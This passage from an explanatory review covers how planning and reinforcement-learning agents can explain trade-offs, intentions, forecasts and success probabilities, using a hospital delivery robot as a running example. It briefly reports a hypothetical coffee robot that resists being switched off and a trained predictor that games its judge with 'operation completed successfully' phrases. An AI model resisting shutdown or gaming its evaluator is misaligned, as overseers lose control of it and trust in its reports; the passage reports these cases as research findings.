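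The bars can also help people who are not developers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants who saw the bars scored significantly higher than those who did not on a test of how well they understood an agent. Maps of what the agent attended to had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Saulières lists several later systems that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

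### When nobody can name a price

People often can't supply the weights that a weighted sum needs. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) avoids weights by describing what a person might want as a list of yes-or-no plan properties, such as "package 1 arrives" or "the same truck carries both packages". A program then finds the minimal conflicts among these properties. Fouilhé and colleagues later used the same kind of conflicts in their conversational planner.

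In one example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. Asked why it isn't delivering the first, the system answers that it would have to give up one of the others. With 16 units, it could deliver all three. In another example, a lift serves four passengers, and carrying one of them conflicts with carrying each of the other three. Asked "Why don't you take her?", the system answers, "Because then I can't transport anybody else."

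These answers hold for every possible plan, whereas a single alternative plan might also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the passenger.

For the hospital robot, two such properties might be "arrives within eight minutes" and "fails on at most 10% of trips". No plan satisfies both, and the nurse can decide which to drop without assigning a numerical weight to either. The drawback is that a yes-or-no property doesn't show how close a plan comes to meeting it. A nine-minute route with a 5% failure rate would fail the first property just as an hour-long route would.

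People found better compromises in two of three tasks when they could ask why a plan didn't satisfy a property, according to *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022). Each task had 100 participants, half of whom could ask these questions. All participants had up to 30 minutes to make the best plan they could, with each property worth a given number of points. In planning a family's afternoon, those who could ask scored higher throughout. In planning truck deliveries, they had a significant advantage from about the fifteenth minute. For a planetary rover, there was no significant difference overall. The rover task had 102 conflicts, compared with 25 for the family and 37 for the trucks, and people who had used the software before coped with it better.

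The advantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked for one. They could not screen the other group in the same way, so the explanation group may have been left with more motivated people.

The study also had to supply scores for preferences, although the method assumes that people can't express their preferences as a score. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), who tried an earlier version on six planning researchers in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, call this a contradiction. Without scores, they would have had no way to tell who had planned well.

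### Preferences that form on the way

People may not know what they would accept until they see actual plans. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller might happily eat at one rated 3.3 if the meal cost less than half as much, but wouldn't think to say so beforehand. A planner that treats 3.8 as a fixed minimum rules that restaurant out.

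Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this using a simulated traveller with hidden preferences. A planner that followed the original request delivered an acceptable trip in 12% of cases. After the researchers added one correct trade-off to the request, the same planner succeeded in 55%. Language-model agents could question the traveller and revise the request, but their revised requests allowed at most 32% of the acceptable trips, compared with 54% for the request with the single added trade-off. These last two percentages give clearly acceptable trips more weight than borderline ones.

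The agents mostly asked about preferences in general. Showing the traveller concrete plans instead, with the same model and the same number of questions, raised the score of the revisions by 9.7 points out of 100. The score combines how many acceptable plans a revision allows with how many unacceptable ones it excludes. An alternative plan can therefore both explain the robot's choice and help people find out whether they agree with it.

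The experiment shows that agents learn more from reactions to plans, but not how real people's preferences develop, because the simulated traveller's preferences were fixed from the start. However, in a check with 20 people, the majority made the same choice as the simulated traveller in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the group split evenly in the other.

Some learning systems train a set of policies, each suited to different weights on the objectives, so that priorities can change later. *TREX* (2026) explains such systems by picking out distinct stretches of behaviour and measuring how each affects every objective. It can then show how the behaviour changes as a user gives one objective more weight.

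### Routes that a weighted sum never picks

A weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise whatever the weights. Suppose the hospital robot could also go through the kitchens, which takes 8 minutes and fails on 14% of trips. This route is Pareto-optimal, because the corridor is less reliable and the passage is slower. But it beats the corridor only if a failure counts as more than about 33 minutes of travel, and beats the passage only if a failure counts as less than about 22. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a robot that minimises the weighted sum will never use the kitchens.

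A nurse who needs the medicine within eight minutes would want this route. The method of Sukkerd and colleagues can find it because it sets a limit on one quality instead of changing the weights. With a limit of eight minutes and the penalty for a failure still at 60, the route through the kitchens scores better than the one through the corridor. The robot would then mention a route that its own planner could never have chosen, and the nurse could ask for it.

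The sum also counts every failure equally, so two failed deliveries count exactly twice as much as one, even if they happen to the same patient on the same morning. If the hospital considers the second failure worse, the designer has to add "second failure in a row" as a quality with its own weight.

### Qualities without a scale or a name

Intrusiveness has no natural unit and is harder to count than minutes or failures, so a listener would learn nothing from an expected intrusiveness of 3.2. Sukkerd and colleagues instead describe events, as in "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations". Someone still has to make up a number for each degree of intrusiveness for the planner to use.

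A language model that chooses between plans has no list of qualities and weights to read out. Users can ask it how it weighed each quality, but its answer may be wrong. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to imitate the choices of 100 invented characters. One character chose between flats based on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The characters' weights were random and never appeared in the training examples. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with weights estimated from the models' own choices.

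The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. It rose to about 0.75 after further training on correct reports about other characters. The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, scored close to zero, so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense.

These models are old by late 2026, and choosing a flat is simpler than planning. Even so, a correlation of 0.75 leaves room for errors that matter to a trade-off. Suppose a robot reported that it counted a failure as 60 minutes, but its choices implied 25. A nurse who believed the report would expect it to use the passage, but it would take the corridor. It is safer to measure the weights as Plunkett and colleagues did for comparison, by giving the model many pairs of options and working out the switch point from its choices.

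### Too many trade-offs to show

Sukkerd and colleagues showed at most three alternatives, because they computed one for each of their robot's three qualities. There can be far more conflicts between plan properties. In Eifler and colleagues' tests on standard planning problems, many tasks had only a handful, but one had 3,060. Finding them all can also take a long time, because the number of combinations to check may double with each added property.

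Answering one question at a time helps because most conflicts don't involve the property a person asks about. Sometimes a summary can replace the list of conflicts. In a card game where the player can finish any two of the four suits, there are four conflicts, and Eifler and colleagues point out that "It is only possible to finish two card suits" covers them all. Their software could not yet find such summaries itself.

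Choosing between goals remains hard even with good answers. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, only 19 of 131 participants found the best possible combination of goals.

For systems that use weights, a switch point for each quality is a compact alternative to a list of plans. Suppose the robot wakes a patient on one in four trips through the passage. If each waking counts as *D* minutes, the passage totals 13 + 0.25*D* minutes and the corridor still totals 18, so the robot should change routes when *D* exceeds 20. The nurse can judge that number as easily as the 27-minute switch point for a failure. But each switch point depends on the other weight. If a failure counts as 40 minutes instead of 60, the switch point for waking a patient drops from 20 minutes to 8. A nurse who disagrees with both weights should give the robot her own and have it recalculate the route.

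## What the system expects to happen

The robot wakes a patient on one in four trips through the passage. A nurse on the night shift would like to know this in advance, even if she doesn't care how the robot weighed it against speed and reliability. She wants a predicted outcome, a phrase that can mean three things. Predictions in these three senses differ when the planning model is wrong, for example if builders' equipment makes 30% of deliveries through the passage fail while the failure rate in the robot's model is still 5%.

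| Meaning of "predicted outcome" | Failed deliveries | Waking the patient |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if the robot goes | 30% of trips | One trip in four |
| What the robot's model predicted when it chose the passage | 5% of trips | One trip in four, if the model includes patients |
| What the robot was aiming at | None, since the aim is to deliver | Not part of the aim |

The nurse needs the first row to decide whether to wait. A developer needs the second row to find out why the robot chose a bad route. Researchers often call the contents of that row the system's beliefs, which here means only its stored predictions. The third row matters to someone handling the patient's complaint because it distinguishes a side effect from a purpose.

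### Foreseen but not intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling intended outcomes from side effects. An outcome counts as intended if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to cause the outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not light the fire if he could get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

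In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

*E*[*U* | π] ≤ *E*[*U* | π̂, with *Y* as it would be under π]

where *E*[*U*] is the expected utility, the agent's measure of how good the result is. *Y* must also contain nothing superfluous, so no smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition.

For the hospital robot, utility is minus the expected cost, so the passage scores −13 and the corridor −18. If the corridor had the passage's 5% failure rate, its cost would fall to 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 9 minutes. The robot would then choose the corridor over the passage, so it intends to deliver the medicine. If the corridor trip instead also woke the patient one time in four, the same cost would be added to both routes and the passage would still be five minutes better. The robot therefore foresees waking the patient but does not intend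 it.

Means to an end count as intended. The robot intends to unlock the passage door because, if the door were sure to be open, it could drive straight through in nine minutes. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. By their definition, the robot intends to resist, although nobody gave it that goal. An explanation that stated only the final aim, "I am fetching coffee", would leave out the resistance.

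The test depends on what the agent's own model contains. Ward and colleagues use a well-known case from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

Few learned systems have a readable model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which involves bringing the outcome about by other means and seeing whether the system changes what it does. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places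 changed course.

Ward and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-4. When someone with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the question added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the person to call an ambulance. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user bomb-making. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

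A list of aims is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast. The night nurse couldn't learn from it that the plan is expected to wake the patient.

### Running the plan forward

Planning systems usually forecast outcomes by forward simulation. A program starts in the current state, looks up the policy's action, and uses the model's probabilities to draw the next state at random. It repeats this until the trip ends. Over a thousand simulated trips through the passage, the robot would deliver the medicine about 950 times, wake the patient about 250 times and fail about 50 times.

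A classical planner already has the model it needs to predict the outcome of its plan. A system that learned by trial and error may have only its Q-values, which estimate the long-term reward of each action. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) suggest training a separate model of how actions change the state. Their example is an agent that has to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The agent represents a state as a pair of coordinates and some features of the neighbouring squares, and its only measure of success is a number. Other programs therefore translate the simulated states into descriptions such as "next to a wall" and the results into outcomes such as "in a trap", marked as good or bad.

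A person can also ask about a different course, such as "Why do you move up and then right instead of right until you hit a wall and then up?" To simulate the alternative, the program needs a policy for it. It makes one by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

*Q*<sub>foil</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sub>bonus</sub>(*s*, *a*)

The bonus applies to the actions named in the question and is just large enough to make the agent prefer them. It shrinks with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent follows the person's suggestion for a while and then returns to its normal behaviour. The program simulates both policies and reports the consequences that only one of them has. For the nurse's question about the corridor, it would report the blocked trolley route and the woken patient but not the handover, which happens on both routes.

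Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one in each pair helped them more. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of the next action, and explanations with ample information to brief ones. The survey measured only preference, and the researchers point out that the best next move was mostly obvious in such a simple grid, which may have made explanations of it seem pointless.

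If the robot reports only the differences, the listener has to remember or work out what the alternative would have done, a drawback that this survey did not examine. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found in a user study that complete explanations of expected behaviour generally worked better than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. So if a full forecast fits in two lines, the robot should probably give it.

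### What the system had learned to expect

A simulation shows what will happen according to the model it runs, so it can't reveal what a learned system expected when it chose. If the robot learned its Q-values during a week of building work in the corridor, it will keep avoiding the corridor after the work ends. A simulation with up-to-date probabilities would show the corridor trips going well, which makes the robot's choice harder to understand.

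Q-values do not show what the system expects to happen either, because different outcomes can have the same Q-value. A Q-value of −13 fits a ten-minute trip with a 5% chance of failure, a one-minute trip with a 20% chance, or a trip that always takes 13 minutes and never fails. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this ambiguity with a small counterexample. An agent starts in a state with two actions, one leading to an upper state and the other to a lower state. Each of these states offers a final step worth 2 and another worth 1. The best path through either state is worth 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever path the agent expects to take, and no method can recover the expected path from that value after training. In longer chains, the same problem affects the value of a single action, because several different futures can follow it.

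Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a belief map **H**, which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, discounted in the same way as rewards. Whenever the agent updates one, it updates the other:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

**H**(*s*, *a*) ← **H**(*s*, *a*) + α[**1**(*s*, *a*) + γ**H**(*s*′, *a*′) − **H**(*s*, *a*)]

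Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The map **1**(*s*, *a*) has a one for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. The second rule has the same form as the first, but it replaces the reward with this map, which records the current visit.

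In a small example, the robot has learned to expect 0.2 failures when it enters the corridor. Entering takes 6 minutes, a failure adds 60 minutes and a delivery adds none. The robot already has the right entries for the two endings, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The robot now makes another corridor trip and fails.

| Entry for "enter the corridor" | Before | Evidence from this trip | After |
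|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to the corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deliveries | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Q-value | −18 | −66 | −22.8 |

Each entry moves a tenth of the way towards the new evidence. The map still matches the Q-value exactly, since 1 × (−6) + 0.28 × (−60) = −22.8. Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if, for every state and action, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding the results gives *Q*(*s*, *a*).

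The paper proves by induction that the map stays consistent throughout training. Both tables start at zero, so they agree at first. Each update mixes the old estimate and new evidence in the same proportions in both tables, so they still agree afterwards. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, which is why the example treats a failed delivery as a separate state.

Yau and colleagues compared belief maps with forward simulation for two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. In blackjack, a player draws cards ("hits") to get close to 21 and loses by going over. In the hand they examined, the player's cards added up to 7 and the dealer was showing a 5. The poorly trained agent's map overestimated the chance of going over 21 after a hit, which explains why the agent stopped drawing too early. No single card can take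 a hand of 7 over 21, so the losses it expected must have come from later draws. Forward simulation shows that the agent stops early but doesn't show the mistaken expectation behind this, as the map does.

The maps can also be compared. In a game where a taxi picks up a passenger, subtracting the second-best action's map from the best action's map showed two different routes of equal value, an example of the ambiguity in the theorem. In another position, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

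A belief map records the outcomes the agent predicts, whether or not it intends them, despite the paper's subtitle, *Explaining Agent Behaviour through Intended Outcomes*. If the robot's states include "patient awake", the map gives 0.25 for that state on a passage trip even if there is no penalty for waking a patient. That figure is useful to the night nurse, but someone who read the map as a list of aims would wrongly conclude that the robot is trying to wake people.

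### What neural networks break

Most large learned systems store their Q-values in a neural network instead of a table. Yau and colleagues train a second network to produce the belief map, but the proof no longer holds because it depends on starting from zero. Networks start with random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree from the beginning, and later updates are not guaranteed to bring them into exact agreement. A table with random starting entries has a milder version of the problem, since it eventually converges to the right numbers of visits.

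With networks, the map is an approximation, so it needs checking. Yau and colleagues still got recognizable routes from the taxi network, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame an accident on the wrong expectation. A developer can partly check the map by multiplying it by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value. A large gap shows that the map is unreliable, but a small gap does not prove it right, because different futures can have the same value.

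The size of the record is another obstacle. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so it needs 3,000 Q-values, but storing a full map for each one takes nine million entries in total. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to only a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), Towers, Du and colleagues shrink the record by having the agent predict its next several rewards separately instead of their sum. This shows when the agent expects a reward and how confident it is of getting it, but it leaves out events that carry no reward, such as waking the patient when the hospital has set no penalty for it.

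### Reading expectations from behaviour

A belief map has to grow with the agent, so it is no help with a system that somebody has already trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a predictive model can sometimes be recovered afterwards. Their method gives the agent many goals, each a choice between two things it cannot both achieve. A competent agent goes for the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities. If *P* is the true probability of some result of an action, the error in the recovered figure is at most

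√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The agent must handle goals with up to *n* stages, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If crossing a corridor fails 20% of the time, and a robot reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with 51 stages, the recovered failure rate is within about 8 percentage points of the true rate.

This is consistent with the theorem of Yau and colleagues, which concerns a single value for a single task. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires an agent that pursues many different goals, and they show that nothing can be recovered from an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action. A robot that has learned only to deliver medicine might not be general enough. In tests on random environments with 20 states, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed some goals completely.

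The recovered model describes the real environment, so it answers the first of the three questions. To recover the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues change one assumption, requiring the agent to act almost optimally according to its own predictions, even if they are wrong. The blackjack player's behaviour might then reveal its exaggerated fear of going over 21, if the player could pursue enough different goals. The proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The original result also requires the agent to see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that requirement and extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, although their behaviour yields a less accurate model.

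*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses only recordings of agents, in this case cooking soup in a video game, to estimate how often each situation leads to each other one. A person then proposes something the agent might want, such as serving soup, and the program calculates the probability that the agent will do it from its current situation. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the program attributes the intention to the agent. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

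By Ward and colleagues' standard, this number is a forecast, not an intention. If someone guessed that the hospital robot wanted to drive past the patient's bed, the recordings of every trip through the passage would confirm the guess.

### Predictions by language-model agents

An agent that operates software also needs to look ahead, because it may not be able to undo an action. Researchers have therefore built models that predict how a screen, a website or a tool will respond. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes agents that query such a model about a tool call before making it.

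Early systems predicted the result of an action in a sentence or two. According to *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), later ones sketch the next screen in text, generate it as an image, or write web code that a browser can display. The paper's own method predicts only an internal representation of what the action will change. This saves computation, but a user can't read the prediction.

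The most detailed accuracy figures come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team. The team recorded agents at work in seven settings, including web search, command lines, programming and phone apps. Language models then predicted the environment's response to an action, and another model compared each of the 2,170 predictions with the real response. The comparison did not penalise errors in unpredictable details, such as timestamps.

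| Setting | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Desktop software | 70.2 |
| Tool calls | 70.1 |
| Programming | 68.5 |
| Phone apps | 61.7 |
| Command line | 59.2 |
| Websites | 54.7 |
| Web search | 37.8 |

The best model overall, which the team had trained for this task, averaged 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. These are similarity scores, not percentages of correct predictions. The models did best on format and consistency and worst on facts. Users would find this hard to deal with, because a predicted screen can look entirely right but contain the wrong numbers.

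The team also ran stricter checks with yes-or-no answers, and GPT-5.4 passed 73% of them on average. Some tested whether a model would predict an error where the real system had produced one. In programming tasks, the best model predicted 65% of these errors. Newer models probably do better, but a missed error is the worst kind of mistake in a preview because the user approves an action that will fail.

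Training can make predictions too optimistic. One model the team trained learned to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully" because the judging model rewarded them. The team countered this partly by adding automatic checks that such phrases could not influence.

A prediction in an agent's log may have played no part in its choice, so a user can't assume that it was what the agent expected when it acted. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the tasks that involved acting, such as crossing a frozen lake or pushing boxes, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were right. Some agents still used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions they did get, and most models other than the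 GPT-5 family did slightly worse with the simulator than without it. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

Most of this work uses predictions to improve the agent's choices rather than to inform users, but users do want to see some of them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students tried a general-purpose agent, and nearly all were dissatisfied that it sent an email without showing it to them first. The students did not want interruptions while it searched for files. The paper recommends a preview just before any action that is irreversible or visible to others. Previewing a whole plan is harder because later steps may depend on results the agent doesn't have yet.

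A preview of the next action can also leave out what that action would cause in combination with earlier ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people wrongly approved 24% of harmful actions when the screen stated the combined consequence, and 33% when it listed the same facts chronologically. The study was small, and the difference could have been due to chance.

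### One future, the worst or all of them

Van der Waa and colleagues offer two options for how much of a prediction to show. The system can follow the most probable result at each step, which gives a single future, or keep all the branches with their probabilities. A designer might also want to show the worst plausible future. For the hospital robot, the choice of which futures to show changes which route looks better.

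| What the robot reports | Passage | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | Delivery in 10 minutes | Delivery in 6 minutes |
| Worst outcome with at least a 10% chance | Delivery in 10 minutes | Failure |
| Worst outcome with at least a 1% chance | Failure | Failure |
| All outcomes | 95% delivery in 10 minutes, 5% failure | 80% delivery in 6 minutes, 20% failure |

Judged only by the most likely outcome, the robot's choice looks like a mistake, because both routes succeed and the corridor is quicker. The most likely outcome of a long plan may also have a low probability. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a delay, the most likely run has no delays, but only 36% of runs go that way.

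The worst plausible outcome depends on the probability below which the designer leaves outcomes out. With a 10% cutoff, the passage seems never to fail. With a 1% cutoff, the two routes look equally bad, and the nurse can't tell that one fails four times as often. People can also mistake a predicted worst case for something that has already happened. *Foresee* (2026), which tested generated previews of later steps in a task, recommends labelling a pictured mistake as hypothetical so that users don't take it for feedback on something they have done. It also warns that a picture of the result may not show why a step matters. For example, two drawings can look identical until the user tries to move one part separately.

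Showing every outcome avoids these problems when there are only two. But if the nurse also wants to know whether the patient will wake, there are four combinations, and with ten events there are 1,024. A belief map is shorter because it gives one number per event, but it doesn't show which events happen together. If the map gives 0.5 for passing each of two patients' beds, the robot may pass exactly one bed on every trip, or both beds on half its trips and neither on the rest. A nurse who wants to move one patient out of the way would need to know which of these patterns the robot will follow.

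## What a stated chance of success means

Most people who ask whether a plan will work want a single number rather than a list of possible outcomes. The hospital robot can give a 95% chance of success for the passage and 80% for the corridor, but neither figure means much by itself. Each depends on what counts as success, when someone asks, and the planning model used to calculate it. Changing any of these can change which route looks better.

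### What counts as success

The 95% is the chance that the medicine reaches the ward at all. A nurse may need more than that.

| Standard of success | Passage | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine arrives | 95% | 80% |
| It arrives within eight minutes | 0% | 80% |
| It arrives and no patient wakes | 71% | 80% |

The chance in the last row is 0.95 × 0.75, which assumes that the corridor passes no sleeping patients and that waking someone in the passage has no effect on the delivery. If the screen shows "95%" without the standard, a nurse with a patient in pain will probably read it as the chance that the medicine arrives in time.

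### A badge that might not work

Suppose the hospital has just replaced its badges, and there is a 10% chance that the robot's new one won't open the passage door. In the robot's planning model, every badge works. The 95% is therefore a conditional probability, meaning the chance of success if the badge works. The chance of success overall is

*P*(success) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5%

The failure probability rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the expected time for the passage rises from 13 minutes to 10 + 0.145 × 60 = 18.7 minutes. The corridor still takes 18 minutes, so it is now the better choice. The passage is better only if the chance of a dead badge is below about 9%.

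Simulating the trip won't reveal this problem, because the simulation uses the same model.

The 85.5% also assumes that the robot gives up if the badge is dead. A policy could instead send it down the corridor, which has an expected time of 18 minutes. With the 4 minutes already spent on the badge and the door, that makes 22 minutes. The expected time for trying the passage first would then be 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 22 = 13.9 minutes, with a 93.5% chance of success, and the robot should fetch the badge after all. So anyone who states a success probability has to know what the robot will do when something goes wrong.

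The correct figure also changes during the trip. Before the robot leaves, its chance of delivering through the passage is 85.5%. That rises to 95% once the door opens, because the badge evidently works, and falls to zero if the door stays shut.

### Past trips and forecasts

The 5% failure rate is uncertain because it comes from two failures in 40 trips. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The corridor is the better route if the passage fails on more than 13.3% of trips, so 40 trips are too few to show which route is best. A nurse would learn more from "two failures in 40 trips" than from "5%".

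A robot may have no record of past attempts at a new task. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to know in that case. Their robots ran on general-purpose models that can attempt almost any household task. They showed 112 people 16 tasks from published evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator, and kept the answers of 101. Before each attempt, participants saw some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two items from its record on a similar task.

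Participants trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher. Each added fact made them feel better informed, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. But participants also valued the descriptions highly because they showed what the risk was. For example, someone who knows that the robot may drop a vase can be ready to catch it.

Participants wanted both the record and the estimate. This makes sense because the record shows real attempts at a different task, while the estimate is for the right task but is only as good as the model behind it. The study could not show how people cope with a bad estimate, because the researchers presented real results to participants as the robot's estimates.

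### Getting a probability from a learned policy

A system that has learned only Q-values has no planning model to simulate. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, compared three ways for such a system to estimate its probability of success. In their main test, a robot had to reach a table in a simulated six-room building. Two mirror-image routes led to the table, and the rooms along the way had exits that ended the attempt in failure.

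The simplest method is to count. For each action *a* in each state *s*, the program records how often the robot has taken the action and how many of those attempts ended in success:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = *T*<sub>success</sub>(*s*, *a*) / *T*<sub>total</sub>(*s*, *a*)

The count starts with the first training attempt, before the robot has learned anything. If the hospital robot failed on 60 of its first 100 trips through the passage and on 5 of the next 100, the method would give a 67.5% chance of success, although the robot now succeeds 95% of the time. The count also includes training attempts in which the robot took some actions at random to explore.

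After 50 attempts, one of the counts in the six-room building put the chance of success at 70% for moving right and 48% for moving left. The routes were mirror images and every move went as intended, so neither was safer. The estimates differed because the robot had learned the right-hand route sooner. "I went right because it had the highest chance of success" would correctly describe the robot's record, but a listener might take it as a fact about the building.

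Another method is to learn the probability alongside the Q-values, in a separate table with its own update rule:

*P*(*s*, *a*) ← *P*(*s*, *a*) + α[φ + *P*(*s*′, *a*′) − *P*(*s*, *a*)]

φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and α is the learning rate. This is close to the belief map of Yau and colleagues, but it records only one event, success. The designer defines success by deciding when φ is 1, so the rewards can include hints that speed up learning without distorting the reported probability.

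Early mistakes gradually lose their effect on this table, unlike on the count, but recent ones can change it too much. Cruz and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3. If the entry for driving through the passage is 0.95 and the next trip fails, the entry drops to 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.665. A smaller learning rate would make the figure steadier, but early mistakes would affect it for longer.

### Turning Q-values into percentages

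The third method needs no extra memory, because it calculates a percentage from the Q-value itself. If the only reward is *R* at the end, and the robot is certain to get it after *n* more steps, discounting gives *Q* = *R*γ<sup>*n*</sup>. The Q-value therefore shows how far away the reward is. Cruz and colleagues convert this distance into a probability with

*P̂* = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(*Q*/*R*) + 1)

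and cut off any result below 0 or above 1. The term σ is the share of moves that go astray at random.

This formula treats a distant goal as an unlikely one. With the discount factor of 0.9 that they used, and no random moves, a success that is completely certain gets these figures:

| Steps to the goal | True chance of success | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 77% |
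| 20 | 100% | 54% |
| 44 | 100% | 0% |

For ten steps, *Q*/*R* is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, half its logarithm is −0.229, and adding 1 gives 77%.

The formula also misstates real risks. If an action ends the task with a 50% chance of success and failure carries no penalty, the Q-value is half the reward and the formula gives 85%. If the penalty instead equals the reward for success, as in the six-room building, the Q-value is zero and the formula gives 0%. Its correction for random moves is also the same whether the robot has one risky move left or ten.

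In the tests, this method still came closest to the count. With 10% of moves going astray, it typically differed from the count by about 8 percentage points or less, while the learned table differed by 12 or 13. This is weak support for the method because the count was itself a doubtful benchmark, Cruz and colleagues had chosen the formula's constants to fit the curves of the other two methods, and the goal was only a few moves from the start, so discounting had little effect.

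For a robot arm that sorts six objects using camera images, the formula gave grabbing an object a 59% chance of success and moving left a 38% chance. There was no count to check these figures against, because the other methods either can't handle camera images or would have needed another neural network.

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, extended the formula to a drone that searches for mailboxes. Some of the drone's Q-values were negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the researchers first rescaled the values in each state to run from just above zero to the maximum reward. The highest Q-value in a state therefore gives a chance of success near 100%, even if it was low before rescaling. The researchers concede that a drone that never learned the task could still report a high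 chance of success.

In one version, a new mailbox appeared whenever the drone found one, so the task never ended. The formula still produced figures of about 95%, but it is unclear what they were probabilities of. A task without an end needs a definition of success, such as "finds a mailbox within the next minute", before it can have a success rate.

If a system will keep using its policy, it would be better to stop training and count successes over new trips. This takes time and, on a real robot, involves some failures. But the result describes the robot's current policy, and anyone can see how many trips it is based on.

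### How people rated the percentages

The percentages were popular, whatever their accuracy. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Each participant read explanations for eight robot actions and rated the usefulness of each explanation from 0 to 10. Each explanation used either a Q-value or a success probability, chosen at random. For example, a robot that had gone east gave as its reason either a Q-value of −0.411 or a 65.6% chance of reaching its goal.

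| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | Q-value | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
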